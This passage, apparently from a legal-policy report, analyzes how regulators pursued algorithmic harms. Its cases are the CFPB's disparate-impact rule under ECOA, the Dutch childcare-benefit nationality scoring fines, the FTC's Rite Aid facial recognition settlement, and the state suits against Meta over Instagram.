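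In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the statute. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, but it lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other civil rights laws. The Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. When the Federal Reserve added the effects test to Regulation B in 1977, it relied entirely on congressional committee reports. The Senate report said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and it cited the Supreme Court's main employment case on disparate impact as a guide.

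The NCLC replies that regulators under both parties read the Act that way for nearly fifty years, and that Congress amended it several times without objecting. It also argues that the phrase "on the basis of" is compatible with disparate impact. The CFPB seems to have the stronger argument about text and its opponents the stronger argument about history, which probably favors the CFPB before the present Supreme Court. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) says that the case will likely reach the Court and that the Court may well rule against disparate impact.

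The new rule applies to lenders until a court sets it aside, and no ruling is close. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May 2026 but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will file briefs until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal district court in Boston on October 29, as their lawyers' spokesman Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

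Intentional discrimination remains illegal under the rule, including the deliberate use of a neutral input as a proxy. An investigator who found a college default rate in a model today would need evidence that somebody had chosen or used it to disadvantage a racial group. Such evidence is likely to be rare, particularly if a computer selected the inputs. The CFPB did not change the rules on reasons for refusal, so Massachusetts's complaint about Earnest's notices still has a federal basis.

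The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so plaintiffs can still use it for mortgages and other home loans. The Act doesn't cover credit cards or ordinary student loans, so cases like these two now depend mostly on the states. On April 22, 2026, the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that a disparate impact may still violate section 296-a, according to Orrick's *NYDFS reiterates companies’ fair lending obligations under state banking laws* (2026). The regulator could repeat the Apple Card analysis under state law alone.

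New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025, and state officials say that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule in September 2026. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association objects because the rule lets challengers use census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants and does not require them to show that a gap is large. The association argues that this pushes lenders to consider race, which federal law forbids. It also complains that its members must now pay to check their underwriting for uneven results, which Massachusetts accused Earnest of failing to do.

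Almost every state has some law against credit discrimination, though not all of these laws clearly cover disparate impact. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and New Jersey among the states with strong laws. Even in those states, a case modeled on Earnest would need some redrafting. The attorney general argued that using the college default rate violated ECOA and therefore Chapter 93A, and the new federal rule undercuts that argument. She separately alleged that the practice was unfair and deceptive under Chapter 93A itself, and a state court could accept that claim however the CFPB interprets ECOA.

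## The Dutch childcare benefits system: from a question about nationality data to a finding of discrimination

Unlike the investigators of Apple Card and Earnest, who could start from a law against credit discrimination, the Dutch data protection authority started from a law about personal data. It asked how the Tax Administration handled the nationality of parents who claimed childcare benefit. Both of its initial legal theories failed, but it eventually found that the government had discriminated against some of those parents.

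### How the Benefits Office chose whom to check

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of formal childcare for about 583,000 households. The Benefits Office, a branch of the Tax Administration, awards the money and recovers overpayments. According to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the Office pays an advance before it can check the claim and may demand the money back long afterwards. This makes the system easy to abuse. From 2011 the Office focused increasingly on fraud, especially after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money.

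In 2013 the Office began using a "risk classification model" to decide which claims its staff should check by hand. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims. It gave each new claim a score from 0 to 1 based on several dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between home and nursery. Each month the 100 claims with the highest scores went to employees, who could not see why a claim had scored high. An employee could ask the parents for documents, and payment could be delayed until the check was over.

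The Office looked for organized fraud differently. A joint team with other parts of the Tax Administration followed up tips about people who might be arranging false claims, often the owners of childcare businesses, and examined the parents who used their services. The team sometimes looked up those parents' risk scores, but the Tax Administration said it did not use the model to choose its cases.

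Some parents whom officials wrongly treated as fraudsters had to repay tens of thousands of euros and spent years in serious financial trouble, as the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) acknowledged in its fine decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The national ombudsman had already concluded in 2017 that the Office was disproportionately harsh.

### A tip about a spreadsheet

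In April 2017 the data protection authority received a tip that the Benefits Office was recording the second nationality of Dutch parents in Excel files. The informant also suspected that the Office checked parents with a foreign nationality more often. A similar tip arrived in July. Nextens, a Dutch tax information service, traced the complaints to a childminding agency in Eindhoven, which had discovered the spreadsheet in 2016, and a nursery in Almere, where half the parents had lost their benefit. Nearly all of those parents were of foreign origin.

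The Tax Administration replied in July 2017 that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to decide whom to check. Both statements were wrong. The regulator discovered the first error when it obtained papers from the ombudsman's 2018 inquiry into the Tax Administration's risk profiles. They showed that second nationalities were still in the Office's main database.

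On April 25, 2019, the regulator's staff visited the Office in Utrecht and handed over a written statement of the two possible GDPR violations they were investigating. Article 9 bans the use of data that reveal race or ethnic origin, with some exceptions, and the regulator wanted to know whether the Office had broken that ban by processing second nationalities. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and the regulator suspected that the Office had made such decisions on the basis of second nationality.

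This statement was far more specific than the CFPB's notice to the college accreditor. It identified the data, the database, the dates and the articles of law. But it did not mention lost benefits or debts, although the nursery had complained about them.

The regulator decided to look at every use of nationality in childcare benefit because of what its staff saw that day. In July it also asked about "first nationality", according to a note to the head of the Tax Administration, Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2019). The regulator still had Article 9 in mind and asked which exception to the ban the Office relied on, in questions that Uijlenbroek (2019) reproduced in the Tax Administration's reply. It extended the deadline three times before it used its power to compel an answer. Its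 chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, later complained that the Tax Administration had misled his staff several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

### Why both opening theories failed

The regulator decided that nationality alone does not reveal race or ethnic origin. Countries have different rules on how people gain, keep and lose a nationality, so nationality is at most an indication of descent. It would fall under the ban if an organization combined it with details such as birthplace, used it to sort people by ethnicity, or could foresee that it would have this effect. The regulator found none of these. Two internal email exchanges mentioned ethnicity, but the regulator accepted the explanation that the writers had meant nationality.

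That was generous, since the Office had once retrieved data on every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality. An official who ordered such a search could surely foresee that it would single out people of Ghanaian descent. However, the regulator concluded only that the evidence was insufficient to show racial discrimination, not that the Office was innocent of it.

The theory about automated decisions failed because an employee reviewed every claim that the model selected. This review gave parents limited protection, because the employee did not know the reasons for the score and being selected could delay a payment. Computers made the routine awards without human help, but Dutch law allows this when a public body applies fixed legal criteria to individual facts.

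The regulator could still rely on Article 5(1)(a), also cited in its April statement, which requires organizations to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. For a public body, processing is lawful if it is necessary for a public task, meaning that the intrusion is proportionate and no less intrusive method would work. The Office needed applicants' nationality to decide who was entitled to childcare benefit, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country legally. The regulator found no such need for the Office's other uses of nationality data.

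### Old records, risk scores and fraud searches

Until January 2014 the Dutch population register listed a citizen's other nationalities. The new register left them out, but the Benefits Office kept the copies it already had. In May 2018 its database still showed a dual nationality for 1.4 million people, and the Office did not finish deleting these records until June 30, 2020. Dutch nationality is enough to qualify for benefit, so the Office did not need to record a second one. The regulator found this storage unlawful but not discriminatory. The model never used the extra records, and counted a parent with Dutch and Turkish nationality as Dutch.

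The model did, however, have an indicator for whether the applicant was Dutch. The Tax Administration said the model had used this indicator since 2013, but the regulator could confirm this only from March 2016, when the surviving records begin, to October 2018. Lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, although it could not produce a high score by itself. The indicator did not match the rules on who could receive the benefit. In the table, "EU" includes Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.

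| Applicant | Meets the nationality or residence condition | Indicator raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, with or without another nationality | Yes | No |
| EU national registered with a Dutch municipality | Yes | Yes |
| EU national not registered | No | Yes |
| Other national with a valid residence permit | Yes | Yes |
| Other national without a permit | No | Yes |

The regulator pointed out that an indicator combining nationality with registration or a permit would have predicted entitlement more accurately. The Office therefore had a less intrusive option, which made its own indicator unnecessary and so unlawful. The Office had already dropped the indicator because retraining showed it no longer helped predict incorrect claims.

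The fraud searches used nationality more directly. In July 2013 an official ordered a monthly list of the nationality of everyone involved in a benefit claim, so that the Office could notice a sudden rise in claims from one group. The regulator could not tell how long this went on, because an employee had deleted the results. One spreadsheet survived in an employee's own files.

The Office also looked up parents' nationalities after tips about particular childcare providers. It believed that a group with a shared background was more likely to be part of an organized scheme. The standard search form requested nationality whether or not it was relevant, and all 213 searches between May 25, 2018 and February 14, 2019 included it. The regulator found no evidence that the information had ever helped a fraud investigation.

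In two cases in 2014, the Office searched for everyone of a particular nationality. One began after officials traced false tax deductions in the returns of 120 to 150 people to an internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In response, the Office retrieved data on all Ghanaian nationals who had recently applied for benefits, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. Its own analysis then suggested that any link was more likely to be neighborhood than nationality. In the other case, the Office retrieved data on 363 Bulgarian applicants after two citizen numbers from an old fraud investigation became active again. It classed 246 of them as risky and decided to send them letters.

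The regulator found all these searches unlawful. The Tax Administration admitted that it had gone too far in its pursuit of fraud.

### How unfair processing became discrimination

So far the regulator had shown only that the Office used data it did not need. The word "fairly" in Article 5 allowed it to go further. It reasoned that processing cannot be fair if it violates a fundamental legal principle, and that the ban on discrimination is one. It took its definition of discrimination from human rights treaties and the Dutch constitution. Under that definition, an organization discriminates if it:

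1. deals with people in sufficiently comparable situations;
2. makes a distinction between them;
3. puts some of them at a disadvantage as a result; and
4. has no reasonable and objective justification for doing so.

The risk model met all four conditions. Dutch and foreign parents were comparable because both were applying for the same benefit. The indicator distinguished between them, and foreign parents were more likely to face a manual check. Under both human rights case law and the GDPR, the Office had to prove that this distinction was justified, and it could not because a more accurate indicator was available.

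The regulator found the fraud searches discriminatory as well. It applied a stricter standard to the Ghanaian and Bulgarian cases, because a government that singles out one nationality needs "very weighty reasons". The Office had none, and the regulator called this processing extremely improper.

The regulator needed little evidence beyond what it had already gathered to find discrimination. The Benefits Office's scorecards listed nationality, so the regulator did not estimate how much more often foreign parents were checked. In the Apple Card case, nobody had found sex among the model's inputs, so New York had to test for disparate impact. If the Dutch model had used a proxy such as postcode instead of nationality, the regulator's reasoning about fairness would not have been enough without statistics.

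Nobody challenged that reasoning before the fine, either. The finance minister accepted the facts and did not dispute the legal analysis. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible for benefits, told parliament that she had endorsed the regulator's conclusions.

### The fines of 2021 and 2022

The regulator fined the minister €2.75 million in a decision dated November 25, 2021, which became public in December. It imposed €750,000 for the old nationality records, €1 million for the risk model and €1 million for the fraud searches. It did not impose a separate fine for discrimination. The regulator's policy set a normal maximum of €750,000 for this kind of unlawful processing, but it moved the model and the searches into a higher category, mainly because a public body had discriminated. This raised each of those two fines by €250,000. The regulator also counted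 the false statements of 2017 against the minister.

Wolfsen said that "unlawful processing with an algorithm has violated the right to non-discrimination," according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. But only €1 million of the €2.75 million fine was for the algorithm. The rest was for old database entries and searches that officials had ordered themselves.

In April 2022 the regulator fined the Tax Administration another €3.7 million, a record at the time, over a separate fraud blacklist called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening. The list contained 270,000 people, according to the Associated Press's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), and Wolfsen said that for more than six years people had often been wrongly labeled as fraudsters, "with dire consequences." According to the European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for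 fraud 'black list'*, the Tax Administration had no statutory basis for the list, much of the information was incorrect, the security was poor, and the privacy officer became involved too late. These violations again concern the handling of data, although the harm was that officials treated innocent people as suspects.

### What the narrow question left out

The regulator asked about nationality data, where its authority was clear and the Office's own files could prove the violation. It would have been much harder to prove that the use of nationality had ruined families. The regulator read the minutes of meetings from March 2018 to April 2019 at which officials chose their next steps in fraud cases, and found no sign that nationality had influenced those choices. At 100 claims a month, the model would have sent about 3,100 claims to employees during the period for which the regulator could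 confirm that it used the nationality indicator. The regulator estimated that the violations had affected hundreds of thousands of people, possibly more than a million, but that figure includes everyone whose nationality the Office had merely stored or scored.

In its fine decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens connected the violations to the wider scandal. It said that the unnecessary use of nationality raised the risk that officials would wrongly treat a parent as a fraudster. This is plausible, but the regulator did not say how many parents officials had wrongly treated this way.

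The regulator also limited its inquiry so that it could publish its findings in time to be useful. In June 2020 the Tax Administration disclosed a weekly search of new claims made from internet addresses in certain countries, which also retrieved nationality. The regulator chose not to investigate that search, and it declined the junior finance minister's suggestion to extend the inquiry to the rest of the Tax Administration.

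Benefits law, not the GDPR, determined whether the Office had been entitled to demand so much money back. Parliament held its own inquiry into the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. Neither of the regulator's fines compensated anyone. Parents had to seek compensation through a separate government scheme, under which the cabinet had promised in December 2020 to pay at least €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim.

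## Rite Aid's facial recognition: the FTC treats a lack of testing as the wrong

The Dutch regulator could see from the Benefits Office's own scorecards that the office used nationality. The FTC had no comparable records when it examined facial recognition at Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, because the company had hardly tried to find out how often its system was wrong. In December 2023, the FTC built its case around this lack of testing, charging Rite Aid with an unfair practice for using the technology without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The company settled before any judge ruled on the theory.

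### What happened when a camera found a match

Rite Aid used facial recognition from October 2012 to July 2020, mostly in and around large cities such as New York, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, according to Fortune (2023). According to the FTC's complaint (2023), Rite Aid kept a watchlist of people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes, usually in its own stores. Employees added pictures from security cameras and their phones, and sometimes photographed a driver's license. The company trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people (FTC, 2023).

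Cameras photographed shoppers as they came in, and software compared each face with the watchlist. It gave each comparison a confidence score, which rated how likely the two pictures were to show the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received a match alert on their phones. The alert showed the two pictures and an instruction, but generally not the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a marginal one.

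The most common instruction was "Approach and Identify". An employee who believed the match was correct was supposed to ask the shopper to leave, and to call the police if the shopper refused. Company policy was to call out the listed person's name first, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. Some alerts told employees only to observe the shopper or provide customer service. Employees who received these alerts recorded asking the shopper to leave more often than they recorded observing the shopper.

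### Why a rare target produces mostly false alarms

A false positive is an alert about somebody who is not the person on the list. Even if the software is accurate, most of its alerts are false positives when very few of the people it checks are on the list.

Suppose another chain has 100,000 visits a day and a watchlist of 10,000 people, who make 20 of those visits. The software recognizes a listed person 90% of the time, so it sends 18 correct alerts. It wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the other shoppers, but there are 99,980 of them, so it also sends about 100 false alerts. About 85% of the day's alerts are wrong, although the software was right about 99.9% of the people who weren't on the list. In general:

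share of alerts that are false = (1 − p) × f ÷ [(1 − p) × f + p × s]

Here p is the share of visits that listed people make, f is the chance of wrongly flagging anyone else, and s is the chance of recognizing a listed person.

A longer list also makes false matches more likely, because the software compares each shopper with every entry. If the chance of confusing a shopper with any one entry is one in ten million, each shopper has about a one in a thousand chance of a false match with a list of 10,000 entries, and about five in a thousand with a list of 50,000.

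| Invented chain, 100,000 visits a day | Visits by listed people | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people on the list | 20 | 18 | 100 | 85% |
| Same list, but listed people make 1% of visits | 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 10% |
| 50,000 on the list, the extra 40,000 living too far away to visit | 20 | 18 | 499 | 97% |

Rite Aid was closer to the last row than its managers may have realized, because its software matched shoppers in one city against people whom employees on the other side of the country had listed.

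### Thousands of errors, but no error rate

The FTC's best evidence of false matches was the location of the alerts. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system sent more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had listed the person. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after a distant alert for the same person that one person was unlikely to have caused both. In one five-day period, a single entry set off over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores, and employees asked some of the matched shoppers to leave.

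An entry that a Bronx store created in May 2020 produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and labeled every one of those "Bad Match". The FTC says this entry accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts in the period, which implies that the system sent more than 20,000 in under three months.

Nobody knows how many of those alerts were false. Rite Aid's first system had no way to record outcomes. The second system had one, but employees left the outcome blank for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. They labeled thousands of the others as false, but those records are not a random sample. An employee who had just embarrassed a customer might have been especially keen to report the mistake, or especially reluctant. A record that an employee had asked someone to leave also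 did not show that the match was right.

The FTC's evidence on race has a similar gap. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. On those figures, a store was about six times as likely to have facial recognition if White people were not the largest group in its area. Rite Aid had prioritized "urban" areas and public transportation routes, which may explain much of the difference, but the effect was still to watch shoppers in Black, Asian and Latino areas more.

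The FTC also found that alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, as were alerts for entries with typically feminine names. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. The FTC's press release said that the system was more likely to generate false positives in Black and Asian communities. That is a reasonable inference, but the complaint doesn't count false positives by area. It does describe individual cases. In one, employees called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

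### What prompted the inquiry

In July 2020 Reuters reported that Rite Aid had installed facial recognition in 200 stores over about eight years, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores*. In the centers of New York and Los Angeles, most of those stores were in poorer, non-white neighborhoods. Gizmodo Australia noted that Reuters found the cameras in 33 of the 75 stores it surveyed. An employee in Detroit complained that the first system "doesn't pick up Black people well." Reuters also reported that a later vendor had links to China.

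Rite Aid stopped using the technology around the time of the story. The FTC alleges that it did so only after learning that press coverage was imminent. In a statement published by Progressive Grocer, Rite Aid says it stopped before the FTC began investigating the technology. These accounts are compatible, and together they establish that Rite Aid learned of the coming coverage, then stopped using the technology, and then came under investigation.

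The Reuters story probably prompted the investigation, but this is an inference. The FTC's file number for the case is 202-3190, and FTC file numbers appear to begin with the fiscal year in which staff opened the matter. Fiscal year 2020 ended on September 30, so staff would have opened this file within about two months of the story, unless it began as an inquiry into something else.

The public record does not show what theory the FTC started with. Its earliest demand with a known date, from December 2022, concerned data security. In 2010 Rite Aid had settled charges that it misrepresented how well it protected personal information. The settlement order required it to vet the companies that handled such information, keep records of the vetting, and give those records to the FTC on request. So for the data security part of the case, the FTC knew the legal duty and the test for a violation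 before it asked for anything. The order also counted a "biometric record" as personal information, which might have given the FTC another way to ask about the facial recognition vendors, but nothing shows that it used the order that way.

The complaint puts much more weight on testing than the Reuters story did, and it doesn't mention China. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal the system to customers or the media, but it did not charge this as a deceptive practice.

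### The unfairness test, step by step

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed in five ways. The company had not considered the risks to shoppers, including higher risks for some because of their race or gender. It had not checked the software's accuracy before using it, had accepted poor-quality images, had barely trained employees, and had not monitored the results. To treat these failures as an unfair practice, the FTC had to connect them to the statutory test, which covers whether consumers were injured, whether they could reasonably have avoided the injury, and whether the benefits outweighed it.

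The FTC's case began with the injury. Employees followed shoppers, searched them, accused them in front of their children or coworkers, and sent them away without medicine they had come to buy. The FTC's 1980 policy letter on unfairness says emotional harm alone is not ordinarily enough, so the searches and lost purchases probably mattered more to the charge than the humiliation did.

The FTC's argument about causation is less direct, because a lack of testing does not by itself lead to an accusation of theft. The FTC reasoned that poor pictures and untrained employees made false accusations more likely. It also reasoned that Rite Aid told employees to act on alerts even though it had no reasonable basis to trust any given one. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC did not have to show that a test in 2012 would have prevented harm to a particular shopper in 2019.

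Shoppers could not reasonably avoid the harm, because Rite Aid had not told them about the cameras and they could not control whether they resembled someone in a blurry photograph.

The FTC's last step was to weigh the injury against the benefits, which it did in one sentence, without estimating how much theft the system prevented. This brief treatment follows from the charge, which was that Rite Aid used facial recognition without safeguards, not that it used facial recognition at all. The relevant benefit was therefore whatever Rite Aid gained by skipping the safeguards, mainly some money and time.

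The same framing made the case far easier to prove. To establish an error rate, the FTC would have had to identify thousands of shoppers years after they had left the store, and Rite Aid would have benefited from never having measured the rate itself. Instead, the FTC could prove the failures from Rite Aid's own documents. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification, and Rite Aid had not asked whether anyone had tested the product. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

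Even so, the FTC had to allege injury, and it could point to real people who were affected, though it could not say how many. This distinguishes the case from the pure process failure that Massachusetts alleged against Earnest.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations and called the system a pilot program in a limited number of stores. The FTC's account is more convincing on that point because it describes a pilot that Rite Aid then expanded. The two sides disagree less about the program's size than their wording suggests. The FTC wrote of "hundreds" of stores, but it also noted that 130 was a majority of those using the system, which puts the total below 260.

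### A ban, deleted models and a duty to test

The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures it had collected and any "data, models, or algorithms" derived from them. It had to tell other companies that had received this material to delete it and confirm the deletion in writing, according to Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* (2024).

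Lawyers call the deletion of models "algorithmic disgorgement". The idea is that a company that deletes improperly obtained data but keeps the software it trained on that data still has most of what it gained. Mondaq notes that the FTC had already used this remedy against Cambridge Analytica and the photo app company Everalbum, both of which it believed had collected personal data improperly.

The deletion remedy fits the Rite Aid case less well. The main charge concerned what the company did with its pictures, and careful testing might have made some of them usable. But many were too poor to produce reliable matches, so deleting them also removed a cause of the errors. The duty to delete probably did not cover a vendor's general software if the vendor had trained it on other people's faces, because that software would not have been derived from Rite Aid's pictures.

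The settlement also covered any automated biometric security system that Rite Aid might use later. The company would need proof of accuracy before starting, and would have to assess the risk of false positives in writing every year, including whether they fell more heavily on people of a particular race, sex, age or disability. It would have to notify people it added to a watchlist or acted against, and answer their complaints. According to the FTC's summary, it would have to shut the system down if it had reason to believe that errors were contributing to a risk of harm. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so it is unlikely to have to carry out these duties.

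### Learning the rule from the complaint

Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition in 2020. The FTC issued its policy statement on biometric information in May 2023. At the same meeting, Bedoya (2023), in *Remarks of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, described a Detroit skating rink that had turned away a teenager after a false match. Seven months later the agency sued Rite Aid, which Morrison Foerster describes as its first Section 5 case over alleged algorithmic bias. No rule had required Rite Aid to measure its false positives. Bedoya then called the settlement a "baseline" for other companies. That would make a standard out of terms that one bankrupt retailer had negotiated and no judge had examined on their merits.

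The legal version of this complaint is the fair-notice objection. The Constitution's guarantee of due process bars the government from punishing people without fair notice of what the law prohibits. Two companies that the FTC had accused of poor data security made closely related arguments in court, with different results.

Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's network three times in 2008 and 2009 and took card details from more than 619,000 people. The FTC alleged that hotels had stored card numbers in readable text, that one system used "micros" as both user name and password, and that Wyndham had failed to watch for the first intruders' malware in case they returned. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never said with "ascertainable certainty" what security it required.

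The Third Circuit rejected that argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), an opinion by Judge Thomas Ambro. The court held that a company is entitled to fair notice of what the statute means, but not of the FTC's views on particular security practices. The National Law Review explains that the stricter standard did not apply because the judges were interpreting the statute themselves instead of deferring to the agency. Wyndham could see from the unfairness test that it had to consider likely injuries, and the FTC had published a guidebook and brought similar cases before the attacks. When Wyndham suggested that the FTC might next sue supermarkets that were careless about banana peels, the court answered, according to JD Supra, that a supermarket where 619,000 customers had slipped should hardly be immune.

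LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had more success against the FTC. A file-sharing program, installed on its billing manager's computer against company policy, exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC alleged a general failure to provide reasonable security and ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable security program. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), Judge Gerald Tjoflat of the Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that such negligence could be an unfair practice. But he held that the order was unenforceable because it told the company to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" without forbidding any specific act (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2018). A court can punish a company for disobeying an order only on clear and convincing evidence, which nobody can provide if the order does not define a violation.

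*LabMD* therefore puts the remedy at more legal risk than the charge. Tjoflat remarked that a narrow order against unauthorized programs might have survived. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) predicted that the FTC might have to tailor its orders to the specific deficiencies it had found, and the Rite Aid settlement looks closer to that. Its five-year ban and yearly written assessment are easy to check, but the requirement to have enough proof of accuracy is harder to check.

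Rite Aid would have had trouble with the objection in any case. The FTC sued in Pennsylvania, where *Wyndham* is binding. The company also had warnings from sources other than the FTC, including vendors' disclaimers, customers' complaints and employees' frustration with false alerts from distant stores. It had written its own standards for picture quality and ignored them. The alleged negligence was ordinary, and a manager could have seen without a policy statement that a store should check a system before calling the police because of its alerts.

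A company that had tested its system and found that, say, 10% of its alerts were false would have a much better argument than Rite Aid had. But it could not have learned from the statute or the Rite Aid case whether 10% was acceptable. The FTC could avoid that question with Rite Aid because the company had done no accuracy tests.

### The FTC after Rytr

All three commissioners who approved the Rite Aid case were Democrats, and the FTC's Republican leadership has since become warier of legal theories like the one behind it. The clearest sign is its treatment of Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool with a feature for generating customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC charged Rytr with an unfair practice and with giving its customers the means to deceive, because the tool could add invented details to a review after a very short prompt. The FTC described what the tool could produce and how many reviews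 some subscribers had generated, but did not identify any shoppers the reviews had misled. The settlement banned Rytr from offering the feature. Two Republican commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025.

That July, the White House told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review earlier investigations and orders for theories of liability that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC reopened and set aside the Rytr order. It concluded that the original complaint had not met the FTC Act's requirements, and objected to condemning a tool just because someone might misuse it.

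The Rite Aid theory still holds under this reasoning, because Rite Aid's own employees confronted shoppers and the FTC had those shoppers' complaints, while any harm from Rytr depended on its customers publishing the fake reviews. But the reasoning does make it harder to bring a case in 2026 if the only evidence is a missing test and a plausible risk. The FTC would also be less likely to include the allegations about race, given the president's 2025 order against disparate impact, though it could still bring the unfairness charge without them.

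The FTC is still willing to penalize companies that advertise accuracy without evidence for it. In 2025 it charged Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, with deception for claiming 98% accuracy when a test on general text had found 53%. Rite Aid made no such claim to its customers, because it had kept the cameras secret from them.

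## Instagram and the state attorneys general: from worry about teenagers to claims about design

Unlike Rite Aid, Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had years of research on how teenagers used its apps. A leak of that research led state attorneys general to investigate in November 2021. They could compare what Meta's researchers had written with what the company told the public, so they didn't need to accuse it of failing to test. It was much harder to prove that Instagram had made teenagers ill. By the end of August 2026, Meta had agreed to pay most of the states up to about $18 billion, and a New Mexico court had ordered it to pay $942 million.

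### What the states said in November 2021

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew from its own research that Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially girls'. According to NDTV, other news organizations then published findings from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked. In May of that year, 44 attorneys general had already urged Meta to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children under 13.

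On November 18, California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont announced they were leading a nationwide investigation under state consumer protection laws. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Healey Co-Leads Nationwide Investigation into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021), the investigation would cover the techniques Meta used to get young people to visit more often and stay longer, and "the resulting harms caused by such extended engagement."

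That phrase assumes the causal link, but elsewhere the same announcement describes Instagram use only as "associated with" harm. The other states' wording also varied. "This activity is harming our young people," Tennessee's attorney general said in *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation Into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021). The New Jersey Attorney General's *Nationwide Coalition Probing Effects of Instagram Usage by Young Users* (2021) described use as "potentially harmful". The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Nationwide Investigation into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021) left open whether Meta had broken the law or put anyone at risk.

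Even so, this investigation began with a fuller theory than most. The states could name the injuries they feared (depression, eating disorders and suicide), the conduct they suspected and the kind of law they would use. They still had to find out whether Meta's techniques kept teenagers on the app, whether the extra time made them ill, and whether teenagers who were already unhappy used it more. They also had not said how they would measure the harm.

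### The claims of 2023

In October 2023 a group of states (33, according to The Texas Tribune, 2026) sued Meta together in federal court in California, and several others sued in their own courts. *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026) sorts the allegations into unfairness, deception and the misuse of children's data.

The states' unfairness claims concerned features that they said induced compulsive use in minors. Ranking software picked the posts most likely to hold users' attention. Endless scrolling and autoplay removed natural stopping points, and notifications drew users back after they had left. The states also objected to visible like counts, which encourage teenagers to compare themselves with others, and to filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

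In their deception claims, the states alleged that Meta had assured parents and the public that its apps were safe for young people while its own staff were finding otherwise.

The states also made a narrower claim about data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires many online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. Meta's rules barred children that young from Instagram, but the states alleged that the company knew they were using it and collected their data anyway.

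The focus on engagement techniques had barely changed since 2021. The investigators had added two claims that were not in Massachusetts's announcement, one about children's data and one accusing Meta of particular false statements. Neither claim required them to prove that Instagram caused depression.

New Mexico sued in December 2023 and made sexual exploitation a central issue, which the Massachusetts announcement had not mentioned. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state alleged that recommendation systems steered children toward explicit material and predatory adults, and that weak age checks let those adults contact the children. It sued under its consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act, and also for public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that harms a whole community. A court can order whoever creates a nuisance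 to stop it and pay to repair the damage.

### What Meta's documents could prove

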